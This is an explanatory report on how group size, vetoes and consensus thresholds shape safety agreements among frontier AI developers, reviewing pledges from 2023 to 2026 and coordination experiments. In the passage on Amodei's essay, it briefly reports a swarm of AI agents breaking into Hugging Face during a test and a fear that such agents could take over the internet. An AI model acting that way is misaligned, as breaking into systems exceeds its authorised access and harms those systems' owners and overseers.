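# Group size, vetoes and consensus thresholds in safety agreements among AI developers

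## Who must agree to what

In a safety agreement among AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems accept shared limits on how they build, test or release them. Interest in such agreements grew quickly in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition on the same theme. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone.

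Support for a safety agreement among AI developers leaves most of its design open, including how many companies must take part, whether each can block a decision, and what share must consent before a rule binds anyone.

### The developers and their options

A *frontier developer* is a company training AI models at or near the highest capability level of the day. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI lead. Their models took the top five places in October's ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, with a best score of 58. Google's best model scored 50, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Google looks closer on another index, where its Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 just behind the leaders, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Meta also ranks above the Chinese companies.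 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The *group size* (n), the number of developers whose conduct matters to the outcome, could be three, five or about ten. The last figure includes Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, the Chinese developers that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names as the ones to watch. The article puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months. Whether a company that far behind counts depends on what the leaders plan to do. It hardly matters to a one-month delay for extra tests, but if the leaders stopped for a year and the followers kept their speed, the followers would become the frontier. Many observers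 believe that Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of Western models. Several of those developers deny it, but if it is true, a pause by the leaders might slow the followers too.

Four kinds of joint decision come up most often. Developers could agree to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, report safety incidents to one another, limit the pace of research, or pause the training of more capable models. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a standards body for testing and incident reporting.

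Pacing and pausing are easy to confuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that pacing does not mean halting training; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on competition law, included a pause among the things developers might agree on, but only if a model breached a safety threshold.

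These options differ in how much each company needs the others. A developer can test its own models and publish its own incidents whatever its rivals do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of AI, proposes a disclosure of governance arrangements that one laboratory could make "next week, without anyone's agreement". It also warns that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Amodei ranks possible deals between governments in a similar order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses the most feasible, tests before release harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. Group size and voting rules therefore matter most for limits on pace and for pauses.

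### Why each developer may prefer to race

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two equally capable developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, and each can show restraint or race. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is 90 percent. The probability of a catastrophe, which would wipe out the prize for both, is 10 percent if both show restraint, 30 percent if one races and 50 percent if both race. Each cell gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

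| | B restrains itself | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains itself | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| A races | 63, 7 | 25, 25 |

If B restrains itself, A's expected payoff is 45 if it does the same and 63 if it races. The 63 is a 70 percent chance of no catastrophe times a 90 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way. If B races, A can expect 7 by holding back and 25 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So both race, with an expected payoff of 25 each and a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, although joint restraint would have given each of them 45 at a 10 percent risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

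The developer that earns 63 is *free riding*, which means it benefits from the safety that the other's restraint provides without restraining itself. Free riding can also be partial. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe in much this way. It finds that when one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for the group, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

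The bottom right cell is also the *default*, the outcome if the parties reach no decision. Today, the default is that both developers carry on. A company that does well under the default loses little if negotiations fail, so it can refuse almost any offer.

The table's fit to real companies is open to dispute. Suppose instead that a single racing developer raises the risk of catastrophe to 60 percent, and two raise it to 70. Racing against a restrained rival now earns 36, less than the 45 from restraint. A developer should then restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same, but should still race if it expects its rival to race (15 against 4). This is a stag hunt, a game in which the players mainly need to trust one another. With these prizes, the game becomes a stag hunt once a single racer raises the risk of catastrophe above 50 percent. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios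 for AI models built on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which suggests that one agreement could contain both games.

Timing also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose their speed at every date, from a full pause to full speed. When the firms have equal capabilities, self-interest alone leads both to pause as long as those capabilities are not too far above the safety threshold. Beyond that point, they race.

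### Four rules that an agreement needs

In September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier laboratories to set up a pacing framework at once. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) calls for a framework that the laboratories negotiate jointly and third parties can verify. The legislators did not say what should happen if one laboratory refused. The answer depends on what the laboratory refuses to do, because an agreement needs separate rules for joining, making decisions, halting and restarting. The table shows one possible set of rules for six developers, five of which have joined.

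| Rule | What it settles | Example | Effect of one refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation threshold | How many must join before the commitment binds any of them | Five of the six | The agreement starts with one developer outside it |
| Consensus threshold (k) | How many members must consent before they adopt or change a rule | Four of the five members | The rule passes over the objection |
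| Trigger rule | Whose finding starts a halt | Any one member, or an outside evaluator | The halt starts anyway |
| Resumption rule | What must happen before work restarts | An evaluator's clearance and the consent of all five members | The halt continues |

A *veto* is one member's power to stop a decision by refusing consent. *Unanimity* gives every member a veto, and when every developer is a member, it means that k equals n. A *supermajority* rule, such as two thirds, gives no single member a veto, though a large enough minority can still block a decision. Political scientists call those who can block a change *veto players*.

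A veto protects the members who prefer the default, which changes from stage to stage. When members vote on a new speed limit, the default is that research continues, so a veto protects a company that wants to keep going. Once a halt is in force, the default is that it stays in force, so a veto over resumption protects the most cautious member, or perhaps one that has fallen behind and wants its rivals to stay put. Requiring unanimity can therefore make an agreement looser or stricter, depending on which decisions require it.

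Proposals tend to be vaguest about halting and resuming. Felstead's conditional pause requires somebody to decide that a model has breached the threshold, but he leaves such details to further work. On resumption, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that most proposals for limiting AI development envision an end to the limits, because broad restrictions prevent benefits as well as risks. That paper concerns treaties between states, but companies would face the same problem. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies AI risk, reported on an open letter whose signers want a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The letter doesn't set a number for either condition or name anyone to judge whether it has been met. If companies copied that wording,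 they would probably argue over whether the conditions had been met, and the result would depend on who had the final say.

### How the threshold changes the odds

Suppose each developer accepts a given proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all accept is about 0.51 with three developers (0.8³) and 0.26 with six (0.8⁶). If only four of the six must accept, the chance of passing is about 0.90, the sum of the chances of exactly four, five and six acceptances (0.25 + 0.39 + 0.26). So a proposal that each developer is likely to accept will probably fail if all six must agree, but will probably pass under a two-thirds rule. For all six to accept with probability 0.8, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.96.

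The weak assumption here is that developers decide independently. They read the same incident reports, and a frightening event can make all of them more likely to accept. Suppose there is an even chance that such an event has just occurred. Each developer accepts with probability 0.95 if it has and 0.65 if it hasn't. Each developer's average probability of accepting is still 0.8, but the chance that enough of them accept together changes.

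| Acceptances needed | Independent views | Shared alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of three | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| All of six | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| At least four of six | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Shared alarm makes unanimity more likely because developers accept in the same periods. It also makes the four-of-six rule less reliable because their refusals cluster too. If the developers' views were perfectly correlated, every rule would succeed with probability 0.8, whatever its threshold.

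Opposed interests could instead push the chance of unanimity below 0.26. A speed limit may take away the leader's lead and give a follower time to catch up, so terms that attract one could put off the other. The arithmetic also treats the proposal as fixed, but in a real negotiation the drafters can weaken it until the last *holdout*, a party whose refusal blocks the agreement or leaves a gap in it, gives in. A high rate of agreement under unanimity may therefore mean that the agreed rules require little.

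### What a vote cannot do

A legislature can pass laws by majority vote because the minority has to obey them anyway. But under a voluntary agreement, if four of six developers vote for a speed limit, the two that lost can resign and carry on as *outsiders*, developers that the agreement does not bind. *Who Can Say No?* makes the same point: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." The 0.90 in the example is therefore the chance that a vote succeeds, not the chance that all six companies slow down.

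Without a government or an enforceable contract to back it, majority rule works only if the agreement is *self-enforcing*, meaning that every member, even when outvoted, prefers staying to leaving. The temptation to leave may be large. The same paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that run for years. A company with bills that large may find it hard to abide by a vote it lost.

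There are five main views on what to build under that constraint. Some would start with a few leading developers, who can settle terms quickly and draw the others in later. Others want one limit that binds every frontier developer, because a single company outside it could keep the race going. A compromise is a commitment that each developer signs in advance and that takes effect only once enough of them have joined. A fourth proposal would let any one party call a halt in an emergency without a vote. The last view is that governments should make this decision by law instead of leaving it to developers.

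## What frontier developers have agreed so far

Frontier developers have signed about half a dozen joint texts on safety since 2023. None caps the speed of research, and only one, a European code of practice, is backed by a law with fines. Developers have gone further on pace in public statements, and in steps that one company took alone, than in any of the joint texts.

### Early pledges, 2023 to 2025

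In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments had no legal force and covered only future models more capable than any then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum, which *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* describes as a non-profit for discussion and action on AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum cannot stop a member from training or releasing a model.

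The next pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, drew a larger and more varied group. Its 16 signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They promised to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said the companies had committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

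On paper, the Seoul commitments include a conditional halt, which is more than the developers have promised one another in any joint text since. But each company set its own risk threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it. The trigger rule was very weak, since no company's finding could stop a rival and a company faced no penalty for ignoring its own.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way, and fines for breaking the relevant rules can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. About two dozen companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, citing legal uncertainty. It gained less by refusing than it would have by refusing a purely voluntary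 pledge, because the Act applied to it anyway. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

### The call for pacing

The employees' petition began as a statement on 28 July and had gathered more than 1,200 names by September. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google.

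The workers who signed the statement did so as employees, and no company took on any obligation. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement also contains no request for anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, but wanted the option of slowing down later with support from a third party. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

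Amodei's essay of 12 September went further. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors since roughly the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

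Amodei proposed three steps, each of which needs a different set of parties:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
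3. The US and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step requires the whole industry in those countries to coordinate, but the essay contains no voting rule or participation threshold for it. Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

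He also wrote that if Western companies alone slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. On that view, the lead limits how much Western companies can slow down, and the limit shrinks whenever a Chinese developer catches up.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei's essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's reply caused the most surprise. He had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

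Only Altman made a specific commitment, saying that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan. None of the three replies gave a figure for how much slower development should be or specified what the company would do if a rival did not slow down, so a developer could endorse pacing in these terms and keep racing until everyone else slowed.

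How much the endorsements matter depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt they could matter a good deal, because a developer that hears its rivals favour restraint has more reason to expect it from them. In a prisoner's dilemma they change very little, since each company gains by racing even if it believes what the others say. That evening David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was a bid for regulation that favoured them.

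Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected for nearly the opposite reason. He feared that the leaders would reach an agreement, and that a few powerful companies from one country would then set standards and limit the pace of development for everyone else.

### A standards body with no public voting rule

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a common standards body by the time the essay appeared, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. Hassabis had publicly proposed one in July. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A fuller report nine days later included a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target launch date of the end of 2026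 or early 2027.

SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set the qualifications that independent auditors need, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define how the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists these tasks, which do not include limiting the pace of research. It also describes a dispute within the working group over whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members think it should because the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

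The companies modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison somewhat overstates SAFA's authority. US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked SAFA's standards could decline to join. The founders also haven't explained what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules.

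The three companies first wanted an industry body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had also told them to reach consensus within the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of The Information's reporting.

Developers were not close to consensus. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta holds that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, without a public or private body governing the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, lists xAI and Nvidia as active opponents of SAFA alongside Meta. This evidence is weaker,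 especially for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because the post gives no reasons for Nvidia's opposition. xAI's opposition is also surprising so soon after Musk's remark that "Dario is right", though he may favour a slower race and still dislike a body that three of his rivals design.

The reported demand does not specify which companies count as the industry or how many of them must agree, and whether SAFA would have met it depends on both. If the industry means these six companies, three were in favour and three against, so SAFA would have failed under unanimity and needed a fourth supporter under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. Leaving out Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, would give SAFA three of five, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would make their views decisive under majority rule, but neither company's view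 of SAFA is public.

If the White House meant unanimity, it gave each opponent a veto over federal involvement. The default also favoured the opponents, because the government would stay out until they changed their minds. But their veto covered only the government's role, so the three founders could keep planning SAFA without federal oversight. It isn't clear how much the objections affected even the decision on federal involvement, since the draft order had run into trouble inside the administration.

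SAFA had not publicly launched by early December 2026, and its membership, board and voting rule are not public. The voting rule could determine whether other developers want to join. If each of the three founders holds a veto, a later member such as Meta would have to accept the existing standards, and any one of these rivals could block changes to them. Under a simple majority rule with six members, the founders would need one other member's vote to pass anything. The founders would probably prefer vetoes, but majority voting would appeal more to the other developers.

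### The White House Accord

Six companies did agree on a text five days after the report on SAFA. On 29 September, President Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign, and thezvi writes that it is unclear whether they refused or nobody asked them.

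Under the Accord, each company should put four layers of control in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unauthorised access to other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
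4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Each signatory can do all of this internally, without a rival's consent. The text sets no limit on speed and no condition under which training must stop. Its opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, is close to the argument Meta had been making against SAFA. That probably helps explain how opponents of a common standards body could sign within days.

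In the one sentence of the Accord that concerns the group, the six companies agree to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". thezvi considers this the most important provision in the document because it may ease fears of antitrust action. The Accord has no procedure for those meetings and doesn't specify whether a standard needs the consent of all six companies, or whether a company that objects has to follow a standard the others adopt. In practice, a member could ignore any standard it disliked, which gives each company something close to a veto over its own obligations.

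The Accord has no legal weight, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) found no penalties in it and no rule on who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

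The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that the Accord's commitments go little further than what frontier companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had already said they would embed outside evaluators. thezvi thinks the external auditor is the most substantive demand, because no company could comfortably admit to lacking the internal controls, the internal team or the board committee. The post also gives a reason to doubt the fourth layer, the board committee. OpenAI already had one at the time of the Hugging Face break-in, and it either did not get the information it needed or failed to act.

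The administration also shifted its position somewhat. Eastland writes that its officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. The president signed an accord that endorses external audits, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss such audits as a fringe demand.

Deadlines followed on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The deadlines make the Accord easier to check because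 outsiders can see whether a company has announced a process, though they can't easily judge its quality. The statement as reported includes no consequence for a company that misses a deadline.

### Later pledges and one delay

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, backed an appeal that the French presidency announced on 9 November. Developers pledged to share information about known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. The announcement had no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the appeal remains open to new supporters.

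On 4 December several developers signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for "responsible development", which grew out of a September meeting with King Charles III. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). One principle is that developers and deployers should share proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

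Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was the most concrete act of pacing in the period, and it involved no joint text. Amodei announced the delay in his essay of 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. He presented it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Six weeks is short beside the year or two he had hoped to gain, and such a delay is easier for a company at the front of the field than for one trying to catch up. Still, none of the joint texts had required any delay to a training run.

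A company that acts alone can reinterpret its own promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei no longer treats voluntary action as enough. He argued in November that the rules should be mandatory because one company that doesn't comply could put the public at risk.

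### Signatures and strictness

These cases may not establish a pattern, such as small groups agreeing on strict rules and large groups on vague ones.

| Text | Companies | Strictest demand | Consequence of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 | Voluntary safety promises for future models | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 | No development or deployment if risks stay too high | None; each company judges itself |
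| EU code of practice, 2025 | About two dozen | Assess and reduce severe risks | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| SAFA, planned | 3 | Standards for testing and incident reports | Not public |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls and an external auditor | None |
| Paris appeal, 2026 | 7 | Risk disclosure and ways to interrupt models | None announced |

If anything, the agreements with more signatories have been stricter. The Seoul promise, the strictest on paper, had 16 signatories, and the EU code, the only text backed by fines, had the most. But the EU code has force because a legislature passed a law, and the Seoul promise was easier to sign because each company kept control of the threshold, so these cases don't show that adding companies makes an agreement stricter.

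The texts differ in almost every respect, not just the number of signatories. Their sponsors include a US president, a French president and a British king. One text is a way of complying with a law, another is a plan for an organisation, and several are statements of principle. The 2026 texts also followed the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made companies more willing to accept outside evaluators, however many companies signed. With six cases and at least four differences that could each explain the result, no comparison can isolate the effect of group size.

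Chance alone could also produce an apparent link between group size and strictness. If three texts with different numbers of signatories are ranked by strictness, and size has no influence, all six possible rankings are equally likely. In one of them strictness rises steadily with size, and in another it falls steadily, so a researcher would find a perfect relationship a third of the time.

The causation may also run the other way, from strict rules to small groups. Companies usually see a text before they decide whether to sign, and a mild text attracts more of them. If the White House had added a speed limit to the Accord, it might have ended up with two or three signatories instead of six. A list of finished agreements would then show small groups with strict rules because the strictness had kept the groups small. The table also leaves out negotiations that failed.

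The number of signatories is also not the same as group size (n). Many of the companies that signed in Seoul or joined the EU code were far from the frontier, and SAFA's three founders face the same rivals whether or not those rivals join. Between 2024 and 2026, n may have changed by a few companies, but the signature counts in the table range from three to about two dozen, mostly because the texts had different sponsors, who invited different companies.

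Following one company across several texts removes some of these differences. Meta joined texts with 6, 7 and 16 signatories, but turned down the EU code, which had about two dozen, and opposed SAFA, a plan with three founders. The number of other companies involved therefore doesn't explain its choices well. Who would judge its conduct may matter more. The texts Meta joined left it largely in charge of its own compliance, whereas a regulator oversees the EU code and SAFA would set common standards. xAI fits this explanation less well, because it accepted the EU code's safety and security chapter, where a regulator has the final say, but reportedly opposed SAFA. It may object less to government supervision than to standards written by its competitors.

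## The case for starting with a few leading developers

If Meta and xAI won't accept standards that their competitors write, two or three leading developers could agree on strict terms first and bring in the others later. This is plausible because few companies are at the frontier. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expects other developers to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, an agreement between those two would cover the most capable models in the world, and each company would have only one partner to monitor.

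Amodei's three steps also include progressively more participants, but the second already covers every frontier company in democratic countries, far more than a group of two or three.

### Why a small group may act at all

The classic argument for small groups comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he asked when self-interested members of a group will provide a *collective good*, which benefits all members whether or not they helped pay for it. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models would be a collective good if the developer that built them shared them with the others.

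Suppose the good costs C, is worth V to the whole group, and gives one member a fraction F of that value. That member gains by paying the whole cost itself if F × V is greater than C. If the tests cost $30 million and are worth $120 million in total, each of three equal developers gets $40 million of that value, so any one of them would build the tests alone. With six equal developers, each gets only $20 million, so none would build them alone.

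Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough to act alone. In an *intermediate* group nobody does, but members notice whether the others contribute, so they may still reach an agreement. In a *latent* group, one member's contribution is too small for anyone to notice, and Olson expected nobody to contribute without separate rewards or coercion. Frontier developers would notice one another's conduct even if there were ten of them. His conclusion about latent groups therefore doesn't apply to them, and the difference between three developers and ten is one of degree.

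Unequal groups have an advantage because one member may gain enough to act alone. If one of the six developers received half the value of the tests, or $60 million, it would build them itself and the other five would get them free. Olson described this as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. But even a privileged group spends too little. A developer that receives a third of the value stops spending once another dollar would bring the group less than three dollars, although the group would gain from any dollar that brought it more than one.

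The example assumes that the total value stays at $120 million as the group grows. If each developer instead gained $40 million regardless of the group's size, any one developer in a group of six would still build the tests. Protection from a catastrophe probably fits this second assumption better, since one developer's safety doesn't use up another's. Larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute them, as the sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in a reply to Olson.

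The objection doesn't affect another part of Olson's argument. Larger groups spend more on communicating, bargaining and running an organisation, and they must spend a minimum amount before they achieve anything. Olson also cited a study of committees which found that, in one bank, the groups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. This finding supports starting with a few developers less than it appears to, because a bank gives its committees the authority to act, while nobody has given two or three AI developers authority over the rest.

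### Stricter terms among fewer members

A group of n developers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three developers, 15 for six and 45 for ten. Any pair may have secrets to protect and promises to check. Kapelko (2026) writes in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that for a single deal, two laboratories must find something worth sharing, divide the intellectual property, write a contract without giving away secrets and set up a way to verify compliance. Kapelko argues that laboratories in a small group have a reason to comply, because violations are easy to see and future deals are almost certain, but that each deal remains expensive.

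If one trusted evaluator can check every developer, a small group has less of an advantage than the number of pairs suggests. Six developers would then need six relationships with the evaluator instead of fifteen with one another.

A smaller group can also agree on stricter terms. Suppose six developers would delay releasing a new model by at most 12, 10, 8, 4, 2 and 0 weeks respectively. If every member must consent, the group can wait only as long as its least willing member accepts. The first three developers could agree on eight weeks. Adding the fourth would cut the delay to four weeks, adding the fifth would cut it to two, and adding the sixth would eliminate it. Three companies waiting eight weeks also produce more total delay (24 company-weeks) than five companies waiting two (10).

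Most of that strictness comes from choosing the right founders. If the three most capable developers were the ones willing to accept up to 12, 4 and 2 weeks, they would settle on 2 weeks. Group size also has some effect of its own. If each developer's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12 weeks, the lowest limit averages 3 weeks among three developers and about 1.7 weeks among six.

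The leaders may not be like-minded either. After endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company with that view might agree to delay releases but would probably refuse to limit research.

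Adding up company-weeks also makes sense only if each company's delay reduces the danger regardless of what the others do. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer, an eight-week delay by three companies achieves little when another company releases its models immediately.

### Growing a group from two

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) studies a game with this weakest-link structure. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and the payoff depends on that choice and on the lowest choice in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns $0.90. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 loses $0.30, while picking 1 guarantees $0.30. The players can't talk, so choosing a high number requires confidence in everyone else.

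Weber collected results from earlier experiments, which show how groups of fixed size were doing by the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Success falls most steeply between two players and three. This is encouraging for a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI, but much less so for a group of three, the number behind SAFA.

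Weber then tested whether a group could start small and grow. Five control groups began with twelve students, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1. Twelve other groups began with two students and grew to twelve over 22 rounds, nearly always one person at a time. In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In the other three, newcomers waited in a separate room and knew nothing of the group's history.

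Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers kept the lowest choice at 7 as they grew to twelve members. Two others held it at 5 and 3, respectively, for most of their time at full size. In three more, it had fallen to 1 by the time the twelfth person joined, and in the last group it fell to 1 soon afterwards. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. The samples are small, and when Weber treated each group as a single observation, the advantage of the informed groups over the control groups was significant only at about the 10 percent level.

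For AI developers, the counterpart of the visible history would be a public record of what the founders promised and whether they complied. Slow growth also seems to matter. In a related experiment that Weber describes, four student managers decided when to add members to their groups. All four initially added members too quickly, and the lowest choice dropped. Two started again more slowly and reached twelve members with lowest choices of 6 and 7. In one group of the main experiment, members came to expect the lowest choice to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and some lowered their own choices in advance. A club that relaxed its terms for its first new member might create the same expectation.

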